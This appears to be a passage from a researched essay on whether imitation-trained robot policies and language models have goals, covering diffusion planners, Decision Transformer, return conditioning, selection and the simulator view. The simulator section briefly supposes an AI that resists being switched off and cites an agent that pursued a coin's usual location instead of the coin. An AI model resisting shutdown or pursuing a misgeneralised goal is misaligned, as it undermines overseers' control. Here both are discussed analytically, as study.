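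Roboticists are still working on this problem. *SEAM* (2026) describes how action chunks generated from independent noise can follow incompatible strategies, such as grasping an object from above and then from the side. *Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinning entry in a robotics competition, pulls each new chunk towards the last few actions of the old one, so that the robot keeps to the approach it has begun. *Execution-Aligned Progressive Noise for Consistent Asynchronous Replanning in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) instead links the starting noise of successive plans, and in the corridor that noise determines the destination.

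Memory can help even more. In *IntentVLA*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) built AliasBench, a test of twelve tasks in which the same view calls for different actions. A robot holding a piece of bread may need to put it in the pan or return it to the plate, depending on what it has just done, and the written instruction is the same in both cases. A model that saw only the current image succeeded 9.0 per cent of the time. Adding the last four images raised this to 10.4 per cent, while four images spread over the last sixteen raised it to 28.1 per cent. A model with a dedicated encoder for recent images reached 45.8 per cent. Lian and colleagues point out that human demonstrators make different choices but each keeps to the one they made, and that a model without memory can reproduce the variety without this consistency.

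### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

A model with memory has a different problem, because its memory includes its own actions. In the training data, an action was evidence about what the demonstrator wanted or knew. At run time, the model generates the actions itself, perhaps at random, but it can still mistakenly treat them as that kind of evidence, as Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Shaking the foundations*.

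Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. In recordings of the expert, each box is opened half the time, and the box opened always holds the prize. A model trained on these recordings without the expert's information therefore picks a box at random and predicts a prize with certainty. A diffusion model that generates whole trajectories would make the same mistake. Each of its plans would end with a prize, because every recording did, but half of them would lead to the frog when carried out.

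The effect can build up over time. In a second example, five slot machines pay out at different rates. The best pays 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which is best but is a little careless, and plays it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice like the expert's, the evidence for machine 3 being the best, relative to any other machine, is

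(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.75) = 2

So a loss doubles the odds in favour of machine 3. The probability that it is the best rises from 20 to 33 per cent, and the chance that the model plays it again rises from 20 to 27 per cent. A correct calculation ignores the model's own choice and uses only the result:

0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3

This lowers the probability to 8 per cent and the chance of playing machine 3 again to 14 per cent. Ortega and colleagues report three sample runs of twenty plays. The model settled on a wrong machine in two of them when it counted its own choices as evidence, but found the best machine in all three when it used the correct calculation.

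The same inference is harmless in the corridor, where a model that has stepped right infers that it is probably a walker who goes right, and continues. A demonstrator's chosen exit affects only that demonstrator's steps, not how the corridor responds to them. A model that conditions on its own steps therefore generates complete walks with the same probabilities as the demonstrators, and those steps give it a destination. Which slot machine is best, however, affects both the demonstrator's choices and the payouts, so a mistaken inference about it loses money. This persistence is useful when the demonstrators' hidden goals were a matter of preference, but it is an error when those goals depended on facts the model lacks.

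*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) explains that a model needs its history to work out what the expert knew, but that history includes the model's own actions, which are not evidence of what the expert knew. According to Ortega and colleagues, recordings alone are in general not enough to solve this. Their remedy requires an expert to label, during training, the right action after the model's own choices. The problem is small if observations quickly reveal what the expert knew.

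Retraining a model on its own experience also helps to correct false confidence. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, trained a small transformer on experts opening a padlock with fifteen switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting every time. The other five had random settings that only the experts knew. The model came to expect the lock to open after it had flipped the switches, as it always had for the experts. After further training on its own attempts, with failures labelled as such, a measure of this false confidence fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, so the model had mainly learned to predict its failures.

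### Recovery from disturbances

Chi and colleagues disturbed a real robot as it did a version of Push-T in which the arm also had to move to a separate area after placing the block. The robot jittered but carried on when a person waved a hand in front of the camera for three seconds. When someone shifted the block during the final adjustments, the robot began to push from the opposite side. When someone moved the block as the robot was leaving for the separate area, the robot turned back, put the block on the target again and then left, a sequence that no demonstration had shown.

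The tests took place in a single episode, so they give no success rate. The model was much worse at correcting itself in a task where two arms unroll a mat. It succeeded in 15 of 20 trials, and failed mainly when the robot missed its first grasp and then kept repeating the same movement.

Returning to a displaced block is strong evidence of a goal on Dennett's criterion, but it may require only a very simple mechanism. Mishra and Manchester (2026), in *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, built a diffusion policy without training a network. Their program computes each denoising step directly from the recordings, blending recorded actions and giving more weight to those from similar situations. In simulated Push-T it covered 80 per cent of the target on average, close to the 79 per cent of one trained version of Diffusion Policy. It also moved a real block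 to the target in 18 of 25 episodes, although all its recordings came from a simulation with different friction. A displaced block resembles the start of some other recording, and repeating the demonstrator's actions from that recording brings the block back. Both this policy and a trained network got stuck in a loop when the block was in the upper left of the area.

### Compounding error

Recovery fails when a disturbance, or the model's own mistake, leads to a situation unlike any in the recordings. Suppose a clone takes a wrong action with probability ε per step in familiar states, and after its first mistake it never finds its way back. In an episode of T steps, a mistake at the first step spoils all T of them, a mistake at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is at most

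ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

With one mistake per thousand steps, this limit is about 5 steps in a 100-step episode and about 500 in a 1,000-step episode. The loss grows with the square of the episode's length, which roboticists call compounding error. If the clone always recovers within k steps, the limit is εkT. For k = 5, that is half a step in the 100-step episode and 5 steps in the 1,000-step episode.

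The quadratic limit describes the worst case, and measuring error over whole trajectories gives a limit that doesn't grow with T. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrators' trajectories and the clone's, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Because the physics is the same for both, it cancels, and D is the sum of the divergences between their action choices along a demonstrated trajectory. Pinsker's inequality then implies that the chance of any outcome differs between the two by at most √(D/2). If D is 0.02 and the demonstrators always finish a task, the clone finishes it at least 90 per cent of the time, whether it takes 100 steps or 1,000, though keeping D that small is harder in a long task. If the demonstrators issued exact motor commands, a clone whose choices vary even slightly has an infinite D, so this limit gives no guarantee.

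Executing chunks may reduce compounding error because the model makes fewer separate decisions. Liu and colleagues are sceptical, since the robot can't correct a deviation until the chunk ends, but Mishra and Manchester report that theoretical work has begun to support the practice. Another remedy is DAgger, in which an expert supplies the right actions for the states the model actually reaches. Ortega and colleagues point out that compounding error matters less as the model gets better at predicting the expert, whereas the slot-machine error remains however well the model fits its data. The corridor clone's wandering is a different problem, because the clone changes direction even though it makes no mistakes in the sense of ε.

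### Reaching for an object that is gone

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, altered the scenes of the LIBERO benchmark to see what robots had learned from it. The models they tested, OpenVLA, π₀ and π₀.₅, all receive written instructions, but replacing the instruction with a meaningless string of letters barely changed the movements, so the results are also relevant to unguided behaviour.

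In one task, a robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When Zhou and colleagues removed the bottle, the robot still reached for where it usually stood and closed its gripper on air. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup. They give these as illustrations and don't say how often they happened, but they did measure the effect of moving objects. Success for OpenVLA and π₀ fell to zero once an object was more than about 0.2 units from its usual place, while π₀.₅ kept some success up to about 0.4 units.

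The authors conclude that the models had memorised action sequences. For these models in these scenes, habit is a better description than a goal combined with a false belief, where the robot wanted the bottle but wrongly perceived it in its old place. A simple habit, "move to this spot and close the gripper", predicts the grasp at air, the grasp at the soup and the failure to follow a bottle in plain view a short distance away. People with a goal and a false belief do behave like this, and the intentional stance allows for false beliefs, but that explanation requires a new false belief for each failure.

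The contrast with Push-T probably has more to do with the recordings than with diffusion. LIBERO's layouts are nearly fixed, so going to the object looks the same as going to its usual place. In Push-T, the block starts in a different position each time, so a model that ignored the block's position would predict the demonstrators' movements badly. The demonstrators may have been equally purposeful in both cases, but only the Push-T recordings show a difference between pursuing a goal and repeating a fixed movement.

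### When actions have new effects

A robot can cope with some changes in its body or surroundings without adapting to them. Chi and colleagues analyse a demonstrator who controls a simple system, s′ = As + Ba, by always choosing a = −Ks. The ideal model plans the action −K(A − BK)ᵗs for t steps ahead, so it must learn something about the dynamics, A and B, to plan ahead.

With A, B and K all equal to 1, s is the distance to a target and the demonstrator covers it in one move. The plan from s is to move by −s and then stay still. If the motor loses half its strength, B becomes 0.5, and a model that executes the whole plan stops halfway. A model that replans after each action halves the remaining distance every time and so converges on the target, but a demonstrator who knew about the motor would have doubled the command and arrived in one move. If someone reverses the motor, the model doubles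 its distance from the target with every action, even with replanning. Replanning takes account of the system's new position but doesn't change the rule for choosing actions, so the model doesn't meet Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent.

Mishra and Manchester saw something similar on their real robot. It sometimes failed because the policy pushed as though a wall would hold the block in place, but the wall existed only in the simulation that supplied the recordings.

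Zhou, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Model Predictive Control*, tried to make adaptation easier by training two diffusion models, one that proposes actions and one that predicts their effects. Their planner draws many action sequences from the first model, uses the second to predict where each leads, and scores the results with an estimate of future reward. They trained this system and Diffuser on a simulated walking robot and then weakened one of its foot joints. Next they retrained both systems on 100 episodes recorded on the damaged robot, but in their own system they changed only the model that predicts effects. The scores were:

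| System | Undamaged | Damaged | Damaged, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate actions and effects | 76.2 | 22.7 | 30.7 |
| Diffuser | 72.9 | 25.9 | 6.8 |

The paper also gives 79.6 for the undamaged Diffuser. The separate system regained about 15 per cent of what it had lost. Diffuser got worse, probably because it learns actions and their effects together. The new recordings came from a policy trained on mixed-quality data and then run on a damaged robot, so retraining taught Diffuser to imitate that policy's behaviour along with the new physics.

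Both systems were guided by estimates of reward, and the gain in the separate system depends on that guidance. If the planner drew one action sequence and executed it without scoring, its behaviour would come entirely from the model that proposes actions, and updating the other model would have no effect. The system adapts here by combining new predictions with an objective. This is the best support for the neutrality claim among these tests, although the proposals still reflect what the demonstrators did.

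Another approach trains the objective into the prior itself. In *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control*, Huang, Balim and colleagues (2025) ran a planner for a four-legged robot in a simulator and retrained it on the results, keeping the trajectories with the highest returns and giving the best of them the most weight. They did this partly because a planner that only imitates can drift into unfamiliar states. The retrained prior favours behaviour that works under the conditions encountered in the simulator, but success was defined by a reward.

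An unguided prior could adapt if the demonstrators in its training data had adapted. Suppose half the data came from healthy robots and half from robots with a weak foot, each controlled by a policy trained for that body. A model given the robot's recent movements could infer from the leg's response which body it was controlling, then make the robot walk like the demonstrators with that body. It would have to base this inference on the leg's response and not on its own commands. Otherwise, if a damaged robot happened to start with a healthy robot's stride, the model would treat that stride as evidence that the foot was sound.

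## What return conditioning and selection add to the prior

Engineers rarely run these models without an objective. Two simple ways to add one are return conditioning, in which a sequence model generates behaviour associated with a specified total reward, and selection, in which a critic picks one of several unguided plans. Both mainly choose among behaviours the model has already learned, so comparing scores with and without them helps separate the objective's contribution from that of the demonstrators.

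### Decision Transformer

The best-known return-conditioned model comes from Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*. It uses a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, and treats a recorded trajectory as a sequence of tokens:

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here R_t is the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards the demonstrator earned from step t until the end. The network receives the last few dozen steps and learns to predict each action from everything before it. Training is therefore behaviour cloning with R_t as an extra input.

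Future rewards are unknown at run time, so the user enters a target, such as an expert's score. After each action, the program subtracts the reward from the target and gives the model the remainder. If the user asked for 100 and the agent has earned 30, the model's new target is 70.

Without the return input, the same network is a plain clone. Chen and colleagues compared the network with and without it on four Atari games, using recordings of a reinforcement learning agent and a scale where a professional player scores 100. On Breakout, the clone scored 139, already better than the professional, and the return input raised the score to 268, though scores on this game varied widely between runs. The return input also raised the Pong score from 85 to 106, but made little difference on the other two games.

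### Reweighting by Bayes' rule

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to work out what an ideal return-conditioned model does:

π(a | s, R) = π(a | s) · P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

The first factor is the behaviour policy. The fraction measures how much more often the return R followed action a in state s than it followed state s in general. An action that no demonstrator took in state s has π(a | s) = 0, so its probability stays zero for every target return. The formula is the tilted distribution again, with the probability of earning R in place of h.

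Suppose 90 of 100 demonstrators turned left at a junction and 10 turned right. Of those who turned left, 10 per cent earned the full reward, as did 60 per cent of those who turned right. Conditioning on the full reward gives left a weight of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and right a weight of 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the model turns right 40 per cent of the time, up from 10 per cent without conditioning. Turning right is six times as likely to earn the full reward, but the model still turns left more often because so many demonstrators did.

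Trained networks sometimes exceed this limit. On the Atari game Seaquest, Chen and colleagues set target returns above that of the best recorded episode, and the model sometimes scored higher than that episode. But when the target is far above anything in the data, the model has to extrapolate, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the training objective doesn't constrain what it does then.

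### Conditioning compared with deleting the worst trajectories

If a target return only reweights the data, one could throw away the poor trajectories, clone the rest and get much the same result. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, tested this on D4RL. They also replaced the transformer with a small ordinary network that receives only the current state and the desired return. Their average scores for the three walking robots were:

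| Source of the recordings | Plain cloning | Cloning the best 10% | Return conditioning, small network | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policies | 2.9 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| One half-trained policy | 56.9 | 58.1 | 57.8 | 61.4 |
| Everything recorded while that policy was learning | 26.9 | 59.7 | 57.4 | 62.0 |
| Half-trained and expert policies | 71.7 | 104.3 | 100.0 | 100.8 |

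Return conditioning adds about 30 points when the demonstrators differ in skill, and between 1 and 5 when they don't. Deleting the worst 90 per cent of trajectories works about as well. So for these robots, the target return mostly controls which demonstrators the model imitates. All the demonstrators except the untrained policies had learned to run forward, so the target determines whether the model imitates better or worse attempts at that goal.

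Emmons and colleagues trained a return-conditioned model on one robot's data from a half-trained policy and an expert one. A target of 100 produced a return of about 70, and a target of 110 produced about 105. No target they tried gave a return in between. The model had learned only two policies, whereas *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the ideal as a family of policies, one for each target return.

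Recent work also suggests that the return input can be much simpler. Successive returns-to-go differ only by the reward just received. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) argues that past rewards are redundant for a model that already has the past observations and actions, so it needs only the latest return-to-go. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, drop the return input altogether. When rewards were sparse, a simple network that cloned only the better trajectories did as well as or better than Decision Transformer. Models trained with a return input may still use it. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the return earned followed the target closely on several tasks.

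Keeping only the best trajectories works less well when data is scarce. Chen and colleagues trained their Atari models on only 1 per cent of the available recordings, and cloning the best tenth of that scored 29 on Breakout and 3 on Pong. Even clumsy trajectories contain information about how the game works. Brandfonbrener and colleagues make the same point in theory, because return conditioning learns from every trajectory while filtering learns only from the ones it keeps.

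In one case where the demonstrators shared the evaluator's goal, return conditioning and selection both did much worse than plain cloning. Emmons and colleagues tested all three on D4RL's kitchen data in which people completed every required task in order. Plain cloning scored 65, the best result of any method they list for that dataset, while cloning only the top tenth scored 4 and return conditioning scored 1.5. The top tenth of a small dataset is very little to learn from, and a return label can't help much when everyone succeeded. Emmons and colleagues had also asked for a return of 110 on a scale where 100 is expert performance, which may have pushed the model outside its training data.

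### Demonstrators with no goal

The opposite case is a grid world with three rooms. The first contains a key, the second is empty and the third has a door, which gives a reward only if the agent picked up the key earlier. Chen and colleagues trained on 10,000 episodes of random actions. These were the success rates:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 3.1% |
| Plain cloning | 1.6% |
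| Cloning only the successful episodes | 95.1% |
| Decision Transformer, asked for success | 94.6% |

Neither the demonstrators nor a clone of them tried to reach the door. All the purposeful behavior in the last two rows came from the reward, as it did in the guided random walks on a line. This is the clearest support for the neutrality claim in the work on return conditioning.

### When a high return was luck

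In the three rooms, the successful episodes were lucky only in the agent's own choices, which an agent can repeat, unlike luck that came from the environment. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses a gambling game in which the demonstrators chose each of three actions a third of the time. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The third is also a gamble but never pays exactly 1.

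If the user asks for a return of 1, the safe action gets a weight of 1/3 × 1 and the bad gamble gets 1/3 × 1/2. The model therefore gambles a third of the time, and on average it earns

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

although a return of 1 was there for the taking. More data wouldn't help, because the model is answering correctly the question of what people who ended up with 1 had done. In the experiment, Decision Transformer earned −0.02.

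Paster and colleagues prove that a model can reliably achieve a target only if conditioning on that target leaves the environment's behaviour unchanged. Their remedy sorts trajectories into groups so that knowing a trajectory's group doesn't help to predict how the environment will respond, then labels each trajectory with its group's average return instead of its own. A model trained on these labels earned the full 1.0 in the gambling game. Against a randomised opponent in Connect Four, the score rose from 0.80 to 0.99.

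Brandfonbrener and colleagues give general conditions under which return conditioning works. The target return must occur in the data from every starting state, with a probability of at least α. The environment may depart from deterministic behaviour with a probability of at most ε per step. And the program must lower the target by each reward received. The average return then falls short of the target by at most

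ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

where H is the number of steps and each reward is between 0 and 1. For ten steps with ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If only one trajectory in a hundred reached the target, the limit rises to 10.2 and guarantees nothing.

The requirement on α is hard to meet even when the environment involves no chance, because a good trajectory can be extremely rare when every step in it is common. In one of the paper's examples, the number of recordings needed grows as 10 to the power H/2, which is ten billion for 20 steps. Dynamic programming methods, which work out the value of each state from the states that can follow it, need the recordings to include each step of a good trajectory, but not the whole trajectory in one recording.

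### Over 6,000 diffusion models

Selection leaves the prior unchanged, so it allows a cleaner comparison. Lu and colleagues trained and evaluated more than 6,000 diffusion models to find out which design choices matter. They first searched for the best combination, which they named Diffusion Veteran, and then changed one component at a time.

Several findings went against common practice. A transformer outperformed the convolutional network of earlier planners on eight of nine tasks, though making it deeper didn't always help. Planning only every few steps, up to every 25th in the mazes, nearly always worked better than planning every step. For robots with many joints, generating only states and using a second network to infer the actions worked better.

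Diffusion Veteran selects among plans using a critic trained to predict the discounted return that followed similar states in the recordings. Lu and colleagues also ran the planner with a single unguided plan and with the two usual kinds of guidance. The table gives average scores. In the first three rows, each method uses its best planning interval. AntMaze is a maze with a four-legged robot, and Adroit is the simulated hand that hammers nails and opens doors.

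| Dataset | One unguided plan | Selection from 50 | Guidance by a reward gradient | Classifier-free guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | 58.8 | 163.6 | 127.3 | 93.5 |
| AntMaze | 68.3 | 83.2 | 71.3 | 57.1 |
| Franka Kitchen | 64.5 | 83.8 | 62.3 | 88.6 |
| Adroit, expert data | 105.5 | 115.4 | 107.4 | 111.7 |
| Adroit, human and cloned data | 16.3 | 23.6 | 16.6 | 23.8 |

Selection performed clearly best in both mazes, but classifier-free guidance did better in Franka Kitchen. Guidance sometimes did worse than using no objective, as classifier-free guidance did in AntMaze.

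The unguided AntMaze score is surprisingly high, since the demonstrators went to many places and the model has no information about which one is the goal. A single visit to the goal counts as success, so a robot that keeps travelling from place to place may eventually succeed. Plain behaviour cloning scored 0 on the same datasets. In theory, a planner that replans at every step should act like a behaviour-cloned policy, so the difference probably comes from how well each network fits the data.

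To explain the Kitchen exception, Lu and colleagues plotted the returns in each dataset. The mazes had many near-optimal trajectories, whereas most of the Kitchen data was mediocre. They propose that selection can beat guidance when the dataset contains a substantial share of expert behaviour. A short calculation shows why this might be so. If a fraction p of unguided plans are good, the probability that at least one of N plans is good is

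1 − (1 − p)^N

If each sampled plan has probability p of being good, the chance that at least one of 50 independent plans is good is 92 per cent for p = 5 per cent, 39 per cent for p = 1 per cent and 5 per cent for p = 0.1 per cent. Selection therefore works well until good plans become rare and then fails quickly, whereas guidance can still steer sampling towards them.

The hypothesis is plausible, but Lu and colleagues formed it after seeing the results, and Kitchen is only one environment. The Adroit results fit it loosely, since selection did better than classifier-free guidance on expert data and equally well on the weaker data. They also mention another possible explanation, which is that their classifier-free guidance conditions on the same return throughout an episode, even though less return remains available as time passes. Decision Transformer avoids this problem by lowering its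 target return as the episode proceeds.

### Good plans in the prior, or a goal in the critic

Selection may only have found good plans that the prior already contained, or the critic may have supplied the goal by choosing among 50 plans that the prior did not rank. Both readings are partly right, and the column for a single unguided plan helps show how much each applies.

On the expert Adroit data, sampling one unguided plan at a time scores 105.5, which is expert level, and selection adds 10 points. Almost all the goal pursuit there comes from the prior, because the demonstrators all did the same tasks used in the test. In Maze2D, where the demonstrators had random destinations, selection nearly triples the score. The prior still supplies competent routes, but the critic must be determining the destination, because training on random destinations would not bias the prior toward the one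 that earns points.

Selection can supply a whole goal in this way, but only if the sampled plans include one that pursues it. Choosing one plan out of 50 conveys at most log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, more than enough to identify one of ten equally likely tasks. Selection can't make any plan more than 50 times as probable as it was under the prior, because the critic can only choose from the 50 plans sampled.

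An objective can also mainly steady a policy's performance rather than supply its goal. In *Modular Diffusion Policy Training*, Chen and Fleming (2025) trained diffusion policies, which generate single actions, on expert recordings of a running robot. Without reward guidance, the policies learned to run and quickly reached nearly the level of the guided baseline, but they got worse as training continued, and their scores varied more. Chen and Fleming attribute the decline to overfitting and recommend stopping training early.

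### Problems with selection

*Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ki, Oh and colleagues, 2025) makes three criticisms of selection: drawing many plans at every step is slow, a small batch may contain no good plan, and in a large batch the critic may overrate a plan unlike anything in the data. In a large maze, a single plan often missed the best route, while with 500 or 5,000 candidates the critic tended to pick unrealistic ones.

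The last problem gets worse with more candidates even if the critic is unbiased. Suppose all the plans are equally good and the critic's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. The winning plan's score is then too high by an average of about 2.2 with 50 candidates and 3.7 with 5,000. With enough candidates, the system selects plans based on the critic's errors rather than the demonstrators' goal or the evaluator's.

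Ki and colleagues instead train a small network to produce starting noise that the unchanged diffusion model turns into high-value plans, with a penalty for straying far from ordinary noise. The method needs only one plan per step. It averaged 81.3 in Kitchen and 83.4 in AntMaze, compared with 74.8 and 79.9 for their own reimplementation of Diffusion Veteran. But the original Diffusion Veteran scored 83.8 and 83.2, so the advantage in quality is doubtful. The method still supports the view that good plans are already in the prior, because it changes only the starting noise.

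Selecting a plan also leaves some of the demonstrators' preferences in place. An and Zhou (2026), in *DPDP*, analyse the step in which a planner turns the next planned state g into an action. If the network that does this learned from the recordings, it follows

p(a | s, g) ∝ P(g | s, a) · π(a | s)

where P(g | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to g. Suppose two actions lead to g equally reliably, and demonstrators used one of them nine times out of ten. The planner will use it nine times out of ten as well, even if the critic that chose the plan would have preferred the other. When An and Zhou replaced π with a policy trained on value estimates, average returns improved in walking and in both kinds of maze.

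They also point out that a high-return plan shows only one possible outcome, so selection can favour plans that depend on luck, just as return conditioning does. D4RL's tasks are close to deterministic, so they rarely expose this problem.

### Joining trajectories

So far, every improvement on the demonstrators has used a reward. A model might improve on them without a reward by stitching, which means joining parts of different trajectories into a better one.

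Suppose half the demonstrators start at A, walk to B or C at random and stop there, earning nothing. The other half start at B and walk to a prize worth 1. No demonstrator went from A to the prize, so a return-conditioned model at A can't respond sensibly to a target of 1. With a target of 0, it goes to B or C with equal probability. Dynamic programming would choose B because B leads to the prize. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a similar example in which return conditioning fails even with infinite data, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls stitching the central limitation of such models.

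Conditioning on a goal's location can work better than conditioning on a return. In AntMaze, where success requires combining parts of trajectories, Emmons and colleagues' small network averaged 25.6 when they gave it a desired return and 53.5 when they gave it the goal's location. They speculate that spatial information helps the network generalise.

A plain clone that sees only its current position stitches by accident. Two thirds of the demonstrators who were ever at B went on to the prize. From A, the clone goes to B half the time and then continues two thirds of the time, so it reaches the prize in a third of its runs, even though no demonstrator who started at A did. But from B it stops a third of the time, whereas every demonstrator who started there reached the prize. Averaged over both starting points, the clone reaches the prize half the time, as the demonstrators did.

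If the state includes everything the environment responds to and every episode ends, a perfect clone takes each action in each state as often, on average, as the demonstrators did. It therefore earns the same average reward as they did, under any reward that adds up over steps. In the two-exit corridor, for example, the clone is slower than the demonstrators from the middle but needs only 1.6 steps from the position next to an exit, and both average 3 steps over the five starting positions.

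Stitching without a reward thus redistributes success without increasing it. A critic can increase it by choosing plans with useful joins, if the model generates them. A diffusion model that fitted whole trajectories perfectly would never generate a plan from A to the prize, but Diffuser can, as its V-shaped paths show.

### Averaging out mistakes

Sampling at low temperature can raise the average without any reward. Suppose a route has ten junctions with two corridors each, and at every junction each demonstrator independently takes the right one with a probability of 70 per cent. A demonstrator completes the route 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 per cent, of the time, and so does a perfect clone. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales:

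| Temperature | Correct at one junction | Whole route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 19% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 72% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 100% |

At low temperature, the clone always follows the majority of demonstrators, which is right at every junction because they made their mistakes independently. The clone therefore achieves their shared goal better than any of them did. Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this effect transcendence. Decision Diffuser's low-temperature denoising has a similar effect. Diffusion Veteran generates its plans at full temperature but by default samples actions at half temperature, which may partly explain its unguided scores.

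Low temperature strengthens whatever behaviour is most common, including shared mistakes. If 70 per cent of demonstrators took the wrong corridor at one junction, the clone's success there falls from 30 per cent to zero as the temperature drops. Low temperature also strengthens the most common goal. Suppose 60 per cent of demonstrators wanted the north exit and 40 per cent the east exit. At full temperature, the clone's choice between them scores 0.03 bits on MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness. Close to zero temperature, the clone always goes north and scores 1 bit, the maximum for two exits, although nobody has given it a reward or told it where to go.

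## The simulator view of language models and how far it carries over

Language models raise the same question as trajectory priors. Before any training on instructions or rewards, a language model has learned only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text written mostly by people. Yet it can write a convincing plan for a smuggler or plea for a rejected lover. One influential view, the simulator view, holds that the goals expressed in such text belong to the characters and that the model has none. If that also holds for trajectory models, an unguided plan could lead to the exit even though the prior has no goal.

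### A rule and its characters

The view comes from *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by a writer who uses the name janus. It calls a predictive model a simulator, and calls the characters and processes the model generates simulacra. The essay mainly compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern both people, who have goals, and rocks, which don't, but have no goals themselves. When a student fails a test, the failure reflects what the student knows, not a gap in the laws of physics. Likewise, a wrong answer from a language model may only mean that the prompt called for a character who would get it wrong.

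Janus's prediction orthogonality thesis holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, at any skill level up to the model's own. The same model can write both sides of an argument, or write an ambitious villain's downfall because stories often end that way.

Janus also argues that training gives the model no reason to want accurate predictions. An agent that wanted them might write text that was easy to continue, or resist being switched off. Training doesn't reward either behaviour, because the loss only compares each prediction with a recorded token, and the model's output never affects what it has to predict next. The same is true of Diffuser, whose training scores noise estimates on recorded trajectories and never executes a plan. Huang and colleagues, however, retrained a four-legged robot's planner on its own most successful runs, so its output did affect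 what it was later trained to predict.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, explains how a model could learn about goals that nobody labelled. Authors write with beliefs and intentions, and inferring these helps a model predict the rest of a document. Andreas tested this with an artificial encyclopedia in which a third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and a third believed both, contradictions included. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without telling it who wrote them. Of the articles it then generated, 31 per cent fitted the first kind of author, 33 per cent the second and 36 per cent only the third. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author with 98 per cent accuracy from the network's internal state partway through an article. Each article was therefore consistent with some kind of author, but the articles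 contradicted one another. Andreas concludes that the network as a whole is clearly not an agent with intentions, though it can act like one when it starts from the right internal state.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) makes a similar point with the game of twenty questions. A person answering the questions has an object in mind, but a language model only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. The paper calls this a superposition, meaning a probability distribution over characters that narrows as the conversation continues. The trajectory prior in the two-exit corridor behaves the same way if it is conditioned on the path so far.

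Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, think the orthogonality thesis is basically right, but they describe the model as predicting what a "camera" would record. For a language model, the camera is the whole process that collected the training text. The model uses a prompt as an observation to infer what the world is probably like. Users can therefore condition on a camera showing a diamond in a vault, but not on the diamond really being there. A maze model has the same limit, because its state doesn't include the planner's destination.

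In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the view to current AI assistants. They think it is risky to attribute goals to a language model but sensible to attribute them to its characters, including the assistant that users talk to. They are unsure how complete this account is.

### From text to trajectories

Janus applies the word "simulator" to models of any kind of data, including pixels and game states, so an unguided trajectory prior qualifies. The parts correspond roughly as follows:

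| Language model | Trajectory model |
|---|---|
| Model with token-by-token sampling | Prior with repeated denoising |
| Prompt | Current state or observation |
| Character | The demonstrator that a sampled trajectory resembles |
| Generating an answer again | Drawing another plan from the same state |

The comparison works well for a maze dataset with random destinations, but less well for many robot datasets, because their contents are so different from text.

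Janus argues that no single goal sums up a language model's training text. Authors want incompatible things and often pursue them badly, and some tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, aren't part of anyone's attempt to achieve something. Andreas adds that automated processes with no intentions produce some of the text. A robot dataset may have none of this variety. In D4RL's recordings from half-trained runners, every action came from a policy that had learned to run forward. That goal sums up the dataset far better than any goal sums up the internet, so Janus's reasoning favours describing a model trained on it as having the goal of running forward.

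The essay leaves open whether a simulator and a reward-trained agent become the same thing when all the training data come from such an agent. In familiar situations they behave alike, because an accurate copy does what the agent would have done. They may differ in unfamiliar ones, but the agent itself may not have the intended goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which an agent earned rewards for collecting a coin at the end of a video-game level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went to the end of the level. Reward training can therefore teach an agent to seek a goal's usual location instead of the goal, much as the LIBERO robots reached for the places where objects had been before they were moved.

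### How little a state reveals

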